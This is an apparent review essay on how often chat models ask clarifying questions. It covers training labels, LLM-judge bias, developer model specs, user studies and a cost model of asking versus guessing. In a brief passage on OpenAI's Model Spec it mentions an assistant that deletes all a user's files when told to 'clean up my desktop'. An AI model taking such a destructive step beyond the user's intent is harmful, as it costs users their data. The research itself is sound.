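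This fits the third step of the proposed mechanism, in which the rater picks the answer. But the count includes every question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?" It also doesn't hold other qualities constant, so the replies with questions may have lost because they were worse in some other way. Most importantly, a language model chose the preferred replies in UltraFeedback, so the count is weak evidence of what human raters like.

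Another experiment suggests that whether preference training raises or lowers the rate depends on its labels. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references in five languages, applied DPO to 1,338 responses plus 30 examples of clearly ambiguous questions that called for clarification. It reports a marked shift towards clarifying and hedging in every language on a test with clear references, where a direct answer was usually appropriate. The result shows that DPO does not always suppress questions, but it cannot be attributed to the 30 examples alone.

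### Newer models

Later studies mostly test finished models, which makes it hard to separate the effects of different training stages. Su and Cardie, for instance, blame reward signals for the gap they found between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, but they didn't train any models to test this.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI models from WildChat, a public collection, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6% of theirs. The "humans" in the paper's summary, which describes models as three times less likely to clarify than humans, are these users. In MultiWOZ, a collection in which people played the assistant, those people also clarified in 2% of turns.

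By this measure, chat models clarify about as often as human assistants, but they ask far fewer follow-up questions relative to their users. In MultiWOZ, users asked about 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants, while users of the chat models asked almost 16 times as many as the models. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Such a reply may include what the user meant, but the user has to find it. The tasks differ between the collections, so some of this contrast may come from what people requested.

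Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They selected these with a model trained to predict whether the user would soon have to correct the assistant, clarify something or ask for more. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which asked the appropriate kind of question about 2% of the time when the prediction called for one, and correctly asked none 96% of the time when it didn't. No model did much better than the rest.

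Such uniform results suggest a cause that the developers share. Single-turn labels are one candidate. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that models may instead learn from their pretraining text to simply carry out instructions. They cite earlier work in which models followed instructions without being trained to do so. If they are right, preference training may merely fail to correct an existing habit. Llama's human-like clarification rate before fine-tuning is some evidence against this, but in that experiment Llama was continuing a conversation between two people, not responding to a request.

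### Other pressures against asking

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and many benchmarks score a single reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for a bias against clarifying questions when a language model judges the replies. On a set of underspecified requests, replies that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, they found six underspecified cases in which one model had asked for clarification, and the reply that asked lost in five of them.

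Six cases are very few, and the researchers deliberately chose requests likely to divide people. The larger comparison also sets questions against replies that cover several readings, so it doesn't show that judges reward replies that guess at one reading without saying so. The comparison does suggest that a developer who relies on such scores will produce models that list possibilities instead of asking, much as the models in WildChat and Bing Chat did. When developers use a similar judge to label training data, they train the same bias directly into the model.

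Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check could also discourage questions, because nobody is there to answer them. A question earns no reward, while an attempt based on a guess may earn full reward. After many thousands of such tasks, a model might keep guessing in conversations where a user could have answered.

There is little evidence that training lowers the clarification rate. On RIFTS, o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers, scored 25.3%, the same as the ordinary chat model GPT-4o. That gives no sign that reasoning training lowers the rate. But GPT-4o hardly ever asked for clarification, so its rate had almost no room to fall, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning training. A better test would compare one model before and after such training, starting from a version that asks fairly often.

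### What developers tell their models

Developers can also tell a model when to ask for clarification through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison compared the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, with the previous version and found a new section on acting versus clarifying. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that when minor details are missing, the user typically wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first".

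This instruction presumably lowers the clarification rate in Anthropic's own chat product. It cannot explain results like those on RIFTS, because the researchers gave each model only the user's request. It is also slight evidence against the theory that training had already removed the habit of asking, because a company has little reason to add such an instruction unless its model was asking more than the company wanted, or seemed likely to.

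OpenAI's written rules have moved towards having the model state its assumptions. The first Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the rule had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version is more cautious about agents. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

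OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision organizes the guidance around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent", and removes most detailed rules on style. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". Neither principle implies a particular clarification rate. A model can be faithful to a user's intent by inferring it correctly or by asking about it.

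A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which it describes as a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to. But such rules can affect training as well as the finished product. If a developer tells raters to prefer a stated assumption over a question when details are minor, the labels will reflect the developer's policy, regardless of what the raters prefer.

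### Are the raters wrong?

Most raters probably use chat models themselves, so if they prefer answers to clarifying questions, their preference may be evidence of what users want.

Raters in a single-turn format don't have to answer a clarifying question, wait for another reply or return to an interrupted task, which should make them more tolerant of questions than users are. But they also don't suffer from a wrong guess, which should make them less tolerant. The training-flaw explanation depends on the second effect being larger. That is plausible, since a wrong guess can look good to someone who doesn't know what the user meant, while anyone can see that a question delays the answer. But the format alone doesn't establish which effect is larger.

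A label can also fail to express a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates genuine preferences from three other sources of labels: people with no real view, people whose view depends on how they happen to frame the comparison, and people who misunderstood the task. Framing seems especially relevant to clarifying questions. A rater who asks which reply does more of the job will choose the answer, but the same rater might choose the clarifying question after asking which reply they would want if they had sent the request.

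Collecting more labels would not solve this. Raters' independent errors around a stable preference tend to cancel out, but raters who all lack the same information can all err in the same direction, and a larger dataset then only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by having the same people compare a clarifying question with a guessed answer twice, once as usual and once after seeing how each conversation ends. If many switch to the question when they see what the guess missed, their original labels were poor evidence of what they wanted. If they still prefer the answer, they probably dislike questions enough to accept some wrong guesses. Zhang, Knox and Choi apply part of this idea by proposing that raters label replies after the question has been answered, but their experiments used simulated users.

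An even better test would have the users who wrote the requests judge the replies and answer the questions themselves. They know what they meant, and they would bear both the effort of answering a question and the consequences of a wrong guess. Researchers could then compare their choices with those of ordinary raters on the same pairs. If ordinary raters chose wrong guesses over questions as often as they chose right ones, while the users rejected the wrong guesses, the ordinary labels would be rewarding the appearance of a complete answer. If both groups turned down questions equally often, even when the guess was wrong, the labels would look much more like a true preference. The replies would also need to be similar in length and polish, since raters may favor a long answer over a one-line question for reasons unrelated to asking.

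Existing preference data will rarely support such comparisons. The datasets typically contain the request, the candidate replies and the rater's choice, but no direct record of the rater's state of mind or what the rater had seen before (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

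## What users say and do when they are asked

Participants' reactions in user studies are better evidence of what users want than the judgments of raters who compare single replies. Participants usually have to answer the clarifying questions and often see the result, while raters never have to answer the questions they judge. Much of this research comes from web search and online shopping, where researchers were testing clarifying questions before chat models were widely used.

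### Search and shopping

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested how many questions people will answer to find a product. Each paid online worker picked a familiar category of Amazon products and read the description of one product in it. The description then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it. The worker could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, the system showed the 16 products it ranked highest, and the worker could stop at any time.

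The researchers ran two versions. In the first, the system replaced any wrong answer with the correct one. In the second, it had to rely on the answers it got.

| | Wrong answers corrected (53 workers) | Real answers used (48 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
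| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Liked the idea of using such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

The means of 11 and 21 questions overstate how patient people typically were, because some very long sessions raise the averages. In the exit questionnaire for the first version, about half of the workers said their limit was 6 to 10 questions.

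The second group probably answered more questions because its wrong answers misled the system and delayed the right product, not because it was more willing to answer. More of its workers also gave up. Each question took little effort, with a median answering time of 4 to 5 seconds, so workers seem to have been put off by questions that brought the product no closer. But the study cannot separate this from the effect of the number of questions, since the second group faced more of both.

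These workers had just read the product description, yet 12 to 17% of their answers contradicted it, and almost another 10% were "not sure". Clarifying questions do not always get the right information, so tests with simulated users who always answer correctly will overstate how much asking helps.

Every worker in this study had to answer questions, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred an immediate guess. Later studies of web search included a group that saw no questions. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues found that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Low-quality and middling questions did harm, and the researchers concluded that users might be better off with no questions in those cases.

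*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when good and bad questions follow one another. The 89 participants did search tasks, such as researching a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. Some used a plain search page, while others saw a question above the results, with answers they could click or ignore. A high-quality question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed five. A medium-quality question asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A low-quality question asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

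| Questions shown during the session | Satisfaction (1–5) | Correct results saved | Session time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 |
| Low-quality only | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 |
| High-quality only | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 |

Participants were most satisfied with high-quality questions and least satisfied with low-quality ones. They clicked an answer for about 63% of the high-quality questions but only 26% of the low-quality ones. People who saw only medium-quality questions were more satisfied than those who saw none, even though they saved fewer correct results.

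The order of the questions also seemed to matter. Satisfaction averaged 3.28 in sessions where a high-quality question came before a low-quality one, and 3.04 where the order was reversed. A good question may only partly make up for an earlier bad one. But participants could see two questions only if they searched at least twice, so these sessions may have involved people who were struggling regardless of the questions.

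These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of the ratings, which are mostly above one point, and the researchers mark none of the satisfaction differences as statistically significant. The result for middling questions also conflicts with the earlier finding that such questions do harm. The advantage of good questions over bad ones is more reliable because both studies found it.

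### Which searches benefit from a question

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, studied which kinds of search benefit most from a clarifying question. They analysed two collections from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which people had labelled clarifying questions as good, fair or bad. Questions tended to get better labels when the user's query was short, which makes sense because a short query leaves more unspecified. They also got better labels when they offered more than two suggested answers. In the newer collection, 65% of questions with two suggestions were labelled good, compared with 85% of those with five.

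Questions were more useful for "faceted" queries than for ambiguous ones. A faceted query has a clear subject but doesn't specify which aspect the user wants, so it is underspecified in the sense used here. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous query often has one meaning that most users intend, so there is less to clarify.

They also conclude that specific questions work better than generic ones, but the evidence on particular wordings is limited. "What are you trying to do?" received no good labels in one collection and only good labels in the other, which contains just 22 different questions. The labels also record judgments about the questions rather than what users did when they saw them.

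*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a study of what Bing users did when they saw clarifying questions. They were more likely to engage with specific questions. Most of the engagement came when a query had many possible meanings, or when it had a dominant meaning that the user had taken for granted. In the second case, users noticed the ambiguity only after searching. Some users may therefore welcome a clarifying question even if they did not realize beforehand that their query was ambiguous.

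*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) reports an analysis of Bing's click logs, which found that clarifying questions improved users' experience. These users were searching for their own purposes, so the evidence is more realistic than a paid experiment. But Bing showed its question together with the results, so anyone who disliked the question could skip it. When a chat assistant asks a question and waits for a reply, the user has to respond before getting an answer.

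### A question or a list of answers

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee et al., 2023) compares two ways of handling an ambiguous factual question. In one, the assistant asks which reading the user means, and the user picks an option and gets the matching answer. In the other, the assistant lists every reading with its answer. For each of 100 questions, three online workers chose the format they would prefer. In 59 cases a majority preferred to be asked, in 33 a majority preferred the list, and in the remaining 8 there was no majority. All three workers preferred to be asked in 23 cases and preferred the list in 5.

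Workers who preferred being asked mentioned ease of use and brevity, while those who preferred the list found it clearer and more specific. All three chose the list only when there were at most three interpretations, presumably because a longer list takes longer to read.

The options did not include a silent guess or a stated assumption. The result therefore does not show whether people would rather be asked than get the most likely answer at once, which is the choice that matters most for chat models. In the Rochester example, the result would favour asking which city the user means over listing colleges in both, but OpenAI prefers a third reply.

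The set-up also favored asking a clarifying question in some ways. The workers were told to imagine reading on a smartphone, where a long list is awkward. They looked at examples and did not have to answer a clarifying question about something they wanted to know. The researchers drew equal numbers of questions with two, three, four, five, and more than five readings, so 60 of the 100 had at least four, while the average in the data is about three. This sampling may not have mattered much, because support for asking was fairly stable across the groups.

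The workers' choices conflict with those of the language-model judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, which preferred lists to questions. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is loose. Still, the conflict suggests that developers who let a model choose between these formats may be training against what many people prefer.

### Chat assistants that ask first

Two studies had people talk to working chat assistants. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 24 participants asked assigned questions to two chatbots based on GPT-4. One answered immediately, while the other first asked the user three, five or seven questions, one at a time. Some of the assigned questions suited a conversation, such as what to do when feeling lost in life, and others were simpler, such as what a newsstand is.

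For questions that suited a conversation, satisfaction averaged 3.64 out of 5 with an immediate answer, 3.44 after three clarifying questions, 3.57 after five, and 4.33 after seven. The last average comes from only 12 conversations, and it is hard to see why seven questions should help when three and five did not. For simpler questions, the immediate answer scored 4.36, and the versions that asked first scored between 4.13 and 4.20.

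Participants' comments explain the ratings better than the averages do. Several said their choice would depend on the topic and how rushed they were. One wanted direct answers when time was short but preferred the other chatbot for a complex situation that needed careful analysis, so a single clarification rate could not suit even this one person.

Huang and colleagues also had online workers read the conversations and rate them. For the questions that suited a conversation, participants rated the solution as more helpful after seven questions than after an immediate answer, at 4.25 compared with 3.57. The outside readers rated the two almost the same, at 3.89 and 3.96. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the worry that raters value questions less than the people who answer them do. Single-turn labels cannot explain the gap, because the readers had seen the whole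 conversation. Participants may have valued the answer more because it was tailored to them, or they may have come to like a conversation they had put effort into.

Participants in that experiment asked questions the researchers had assigned. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google let people ask about their own health. They ran three rounds of interviews and then a larger experiment.

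In the first round, 8 of 10 participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before giving any answer. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. The alternative also asked questions, but only after giving an answer, so the result shows that people were willing to wait for an answer, not that they preferred being asked questions to not being asked any.

In the second round, the assistant placed its questions inside long answers, sometimes in the middle, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Yet 6 of the 10 preferred this assistant to the ordinary one. Users may therefore leave questions unanswered even when the questions do not annoy them and they like the assistant that asks them.

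For the main experiment, the team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask more clarifying questions. It showed its best answer so far in a side panel and asked its questions in the main conversation. Each of 130 participants used both this assistant and the unmodified model, in random order and without being told which was which. The trained assistant asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the unmodified model.

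In the direct comparison, participants found the assistant that asked clarifying questions more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. But they showed no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose for a future topic. The helpfulness ratings therefore don't prove that users want more questions, since people may find an assistant more helpful without finding the improvement worth the extra effort.

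The benefit may also be specific to certain health questions. When people wanted to know what was causing a symptom, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the assistant that asked questions and 3.3 with the other. For other topics, such as diet or treatment, conversations with the assistant that asked questions were if anything shorter. Someone with an unexplained symptom may not know which details matter, and is used to doctors asking about them. The experiment changed both the layout and the number of questions, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An answer was also always visible, so the experiment does not show how people would react if they had to reply before seeing one.

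### Why liking a question differs from benefiting from it

*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* mentions a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved users' experience even when the system performed no better. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarifying questions make people less careful with the answer that follows.

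The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment, buying a car or choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance to control which flaws they contained.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether to install the lock oneself or pay someone else. The assistant could ask about the preference, but the requirement was already in the written brief, which stayed on the screen.

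Each participant saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock personally might get a plan that respected this wish but failed the task because it needed a part that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error just by comparing the recommendation with the brief, but even this was hard. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

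| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
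| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also checked less and accepted more faulty recommendations. They named the planted error in 30% of the faulty cases, compared with 38% in the other group, and later reported noticing it in 40% of cases, compared with 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the evidence that people accepted more faulty recommendations is stronger than the evidence that they became worse at spotting errors.

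The acceptance figures support the same conclusion. Questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13. The gap between the two stayed about the same, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well as before, but they were more willing to accept both.

How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the recommendations were faulty. If only 10% were faulty and people accepted correct and faulty recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, asking questions would lead users to accept about 14 more correct recommendations and about one more faulty one for every 100 recommendations. That could be worthwhile for dinner plans but not for medication.

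Most of the errors that participants accepted were in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error in one of those parts, but only 43% of those with an error in the part it had not asked about. The 43% is close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, much as an exchange between two people establishes common ground. Or the paragraph may simply look right because it contains what the participant has just asked for. Participants had also already thought about the topic while answering, which may have made the recommendation quicker to read. Review time was measured only from when the recommendation arrived, so some of the 26-second reduction may reflect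 time spent earlier, thinking about the questions.

The questions did help. Participants who had answered them asked for changes on grounds of personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who had not been asked. But the experiment probably overstates how much the questions improved the fit of the recommendations. Without questions, the assistant chose at random between two options for each of three preferences, so it matched the participant on an average of 1.5. With questions, it matched the two preferences it had asked about and chose the third at random, for an average of 2.5. A real assistant should usually guess better than chance, so its questions would add less.

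Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the errors. A developer who looked only at those ratings would conclude that the questions had worked without problems. In *RLHS*, misleading early ratings favoured confident false answers, whereas here they favoured an assistant that asked questions. Immediate satisfaction can therefore mislead in either direction, and finding out whether a question helped requires checking the finished result against what the user needed.

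### What kind of question annoys people

The evidence that clarifying questions annoy users is strongest for questions that don't help. In the shopping study, irrelevant questions drove away 22% of the workers when the system had to use their real answers. In web search, people who saw only low-quality questions were less satisfied than people who saw none.

The second finding is partly circular. The researchers classed a question as low-quality if experts and pilot users thought it useless or off-topic, so other users could be expected to dislike it too. The experiment's contribution is the comparison with asking nothing. An assistant that cannot tell whether its question is good takes a risk by asking it.

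Repeated questions can annoy people as well, though the evidence is weaker. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat assistant in public use whose replies came from a group of online workers. The workers disagreed about when a conversation was over, so users might have to confirm several times that they needed nothing else. One user eventually replied, "Why keep asking?" This is a single anecdote, and it concerns closing questions rather than clarifying ones. The shopping study provides better evidence, since a third of the second group stopped because they were tired of answering. When Huang and colleagues piloted their chatbot with ten or more questions, the sessions ran past an hour and a half and wore participants out.

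There is less evidence that people dislike being asked relevant questions in itself. In Zheng and colleagues' study, only 17% of participants agreed that answering the two questions had been extra effort, and on average they rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. The best evidence that people do dislike being asked is that participants were slightly less satisfied when Huang's chatbot asked questions before dealing with a simple request. The difference was about 0.2 points and may be due to chance, but it fits participants' comments about wanting quick answers when they were in a hurry.

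These studies suggest that most people will accept one or two relevant questions when the task is complicated enough to need them, but lose patience when questions are irrelevant or seem to lead nowhere. The claim that users dislike being questioned is therefore too broad. A developer who has seen users complain about questions would need to know which kind they meant before deciding that the assistant should ask fewer.

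### Would real users stay?

People who are paid to finish a study have a reason to put up with questions that might make an ordinary user close the window. In Google's main health experiment, participants had to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, so their longer conversations with the one that asked questions don't show that people would stay with it at home. But a fixed fee may also make participants less patient than someone who badly wants a good answer, because they earn less per minute if questions slow them down. The fee may also have encouraged Zheng's participants to review the recommendation faster to make up for the time they had spent on the questions.

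The questions were also often better than those an assistant would ask on its own. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 draft 54 candidates, and two researchers rated them to select the best 18. In the study by Lee and colleagues, human editors revised 72% of the drafts by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Zou, Sun and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and kept a question only if experts and pilot users agreed on its quality. These studies show how people react to good questions, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer made a current model ask more often, because some of the added questions would be poor.

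Most participants also had little at stake. Zheng's participants did not have to live in the apartment they chose, and Huang's had no particular reason to care about the answers. A person with a real problem might take more care over a question and in checking the answer. The health studies avoid this weakness, but their participants volunteered to discuss a health question with an AI system and may be more patient than most people.

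None of these studies reports how many users of a deployed chat assistant leave after a clarifying question. A company could measure this by having its assistant ask a question in a random half of suitable conversations and answer directly in the rest. Counting departures alone would be misleading, because a user who leaves after an answer may have got what they wanted or given up, while one who leaves after a question has usually got nothing. The company would also need to record how many users answered the question, how many had to correct the eventual answer, and how many came back later with the same problem.

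## How often the best guess is right and when a question is worth asking

Even a relevant question takes the user some time, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess at the user's meaning is right. (Earlier, p stood for the share of requests that need a question.) Let L be what a wrong guess costs the user, and c the question cost. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking costs c if the reply always settles the matter. Asking therefore pays when

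(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

Suppose a clarifying question takes 15 seconds to read and answer. If a wrong chat answer takes 45 seconds to correct, asking saves time on average only when the best guess has less than a 2/3 chance of being right. If a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes of an agent's run, asking saves time whenever that chance is below about 99.2%. An assistant that is 90% sure should answer in the chat case, where guessing wastes 4.5 seconds on average, and ask in the agent case, where guessing wastes three minutes on average.

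A low clarification rate can therefore suit quick factual questions and still be a serious fault in an agent. In chat, the user also loses little time when the model asks unnecessarily or fails to ask when it should. If the best guess has a 50% chance of being right, asking saves the user only 7.5 seconds on average, and if the chance is 95%, asking wastes about 13 seconds.

### Imperfect questions and different users

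Some questions don't resolve the doubt. If a question resolves it with probability r and otherwise tells the assistant nothing, asking is worthwhile when r(1 − p)L > c. With r = 0.8, the chat threshold falls from 67% to 58%, and the agent threshold falls only from 99.2% to 99.0%.

Misleading replies do more damage because they can turn a right guess into a wrong one. If a reply misleads the assistant with probability e, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p − e)L > c. If e is 12%, the lower of the two error rates in the shopping study, the chat threshold falls to 55% and the agent threshold to 87%. People probably make fewer mistakes about their own wishes than about a product description they have just read. Still, a confusing question before a long task can do far more harm than taking up 15 seconds.

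Users also value their time differently, but this alone doesn't change the threshold, which depends on the ratio of c to L. If a user's minutes are worth twice as much, the question and the wrong guess both count twice as much, and the ratio stays the same. The ratio does change with the user's situation. A user who has left the room may take 20 minutes to reply, and if the agent has to wait, asking is worthwhile only when p is below 1/3. Another user may be busy with other work during the run and lose only the two minutes needed to explain the mistake, which puts the threshold at 87.5%.

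An assistant could be told how much weight to give such drawbacks. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Google model to maximise accuracy on a 100-point scale, minus a stated penalty for each question and each word of the final answer. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it when the penalty per question is below 10. If listing several readings of the request would bring the same gain but add 40 words, the model should list them when the penalty per word is below 0.25. The trained model adjusted to these penalties, including values it had not met in training. Models that were given the penalties in their prompt but not trained this way failed to adjust, even when they reasoned step by step. Someone still has to set the penalties, and the users in the experiment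 were simulated.

### Telling a model to ask

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking for clarification over whole conversations. They used ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, requests for database queries from Ambrosia, and requests for charts from nvBench 2.0, and ran a separate conversation for each interpretation of each request.

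A simulated user held one reading and a short list of details that set it apart from the others. If the model answered under a different reading, the simulated user corrected it. If the model asked about a detail on the list, it got the answer, and if it asked about anything else, it could use its best judgment. The conversation ended when the answer fitted that reading, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues counted three kinds of fault: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. They gave irrelevant questions less weight early in a conversation, when much was still unresolved. They called a conversation "clean" if it had none of these faults.

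With no instruction about ambiguity, all four models tested usually answered without asking for clarification first. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. One was to clarify every ambiguity and assume nothing. They developed another by using a coding assistant to find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and turn them into rules. Under these rules, the model had to put all its questions in one message, accept each reply as final, and not ask where a clear convention exists.

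| Test | Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Accuracy (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 63.5 | 31.8 |
| AmbigQA | Blunt | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 59.8 | 24.6 |
| AmbigQA | Tuned | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 64.7 | 39.5 |
| Ambrosia | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 66.2 | 36.0 |
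| Ambrosia | Blunt | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 61.7 | 17.4 |
| Ambrosia | Tuned | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 68.7 | 44.8 |
| nvBench 2.0 | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 69.5 | 19.9 |
| nvBench 2.0 | Blunt | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 70.1 | 29.6 |
| nvBench 2.0 | Tuned | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 69.3 | 32.0 |

On AmbigQA, the blunt instruction reduced wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but it more than doubled conversation length and left fewer conversations clean. The model kept asking about finer details of points the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had already understood. The same pattern was stronger on Ambrosia. On the chart requests, however, the blunt instruction raised the share of clean conversations by almost ten points and added only half a turn. The data table limits what a chart request can mean, so a question is more likely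 to concern something that matters.

These figures also show how many extra turns it takes to avoid each wrong assumption, after subtracting the turns saved on corrections. On AmbigQA, the blunt instruction added 2.30 turns and removed 0.53 wrong assumptions, or about 4.3 extra turns for each one removed. The tuned instruction added only about 1.5 turns for each. On Ambrosia, the ratios were 2.7 for the blunt instruction and 0.8 for the tuned one, and on the chart requests both were close to one. So the blunt instruction is worthwhile on AmbigQA only if a wrong assumption does more harm than four extra turns, which might be true before a long agent run but is hardly true for a trivia question.

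The clean share hides this difference because one redundant "just to confirm" disqualifies a conversation just as a wrong assumption does. The simulated user also noticed every wrong assumption, which real users won't. Every request was ambiguous, and the model was told this in both instructions, so the experiment can't show how many needless questions the tuned instruction would produce on clear requests. The tuned instruction's advantage over no instruction is unlikely to be noise, since the clean share varied by only about three points between repeated runs. But the tuning conversations came from the same three collections as the test conversations.

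### Why such tests understate how often guesses succeed

The AmbigQA test gives equal weight to every reading, and its questions have 3.2 readings on average. Its 1,142 questions became 3,649 conversations. A model that answers each question under one reading can match only one conversation per question, which is 31% of the total. GPT-5.4's clean share of 31.8% is therefore about as high as plain guessing can go. A model that knew exactly what most people mean by each question would do no better. (The corresponding ceilings are 42% on Ambrosia and 33% on nvBench 2.0, so there GPT-5.4's guesses did have room to improve.)

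Real users mostly mean the common reading of an ambiguous question. Dutta and colleagues list choosing a dominant reading as an error, such as the American version over the British one or the film over the radio programme. Under their tuned instruction, the model should not default to the most prominent reading. That rule makes sense in a test where a rare reading counts as much as a common one, but it could cause many needless questions with real users.

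*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) has the best available data on how much the weighting matters. AmbigQA reuses questions from an older collection, Natural Questions, whose annotators had answered them before anyone listed the different readings. Zhang and Choi treated each of those answers as a sample of the question's intended reading. They scored the same models twice, once with all readings weighted equally and once with the sampled readings.

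GPT-3's direct answers were right 22.7% of the time with equal weights and 51.8% with the sampled readings. Giving it a clarifying question and the reply raised accuracy by 18.1 points with equal weights but only 10.0 with the sampled readings. Equal weighting therefore understated the accuracy of GPT-3's guesses by more than half and almost doubled the apparent benefit of clarification. The four LLaMA-2 models' direct answers were also far more accurate with the sampled readings, though one of the models gained slightly more from clarification with those readings than with equal weights.

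The 51.8% also reflects questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly but couldn't answer, so it is not an estimate of p. Dividing it by the accuracy after clarification, 61.8%, roughly removes this effect and gives 84%. The same calculation gives 69 to 79% for the LLaMA-2 models. These estimates are probably too high, since models tend to answer common readings more accurately. When all readings are weighted equally, the calculation gives 56% for GPT-3, which is above the 50% maximum for a single guess when every question has at least two readings.

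The true value of p for these ambiguous questions may therefore be close to 2/3, the threshold in the chat example. If so, always guessing and always asking would work about equally well for users on average, and an assistant would gain most by distinguishing questions with one dominant reading from those that are evenly split. Across all requests, p must be higher because most requests are clearer than these. For an agent about to spend half an hour on a task, even an 84% chance of guessing right is far too low to proceed without asking.

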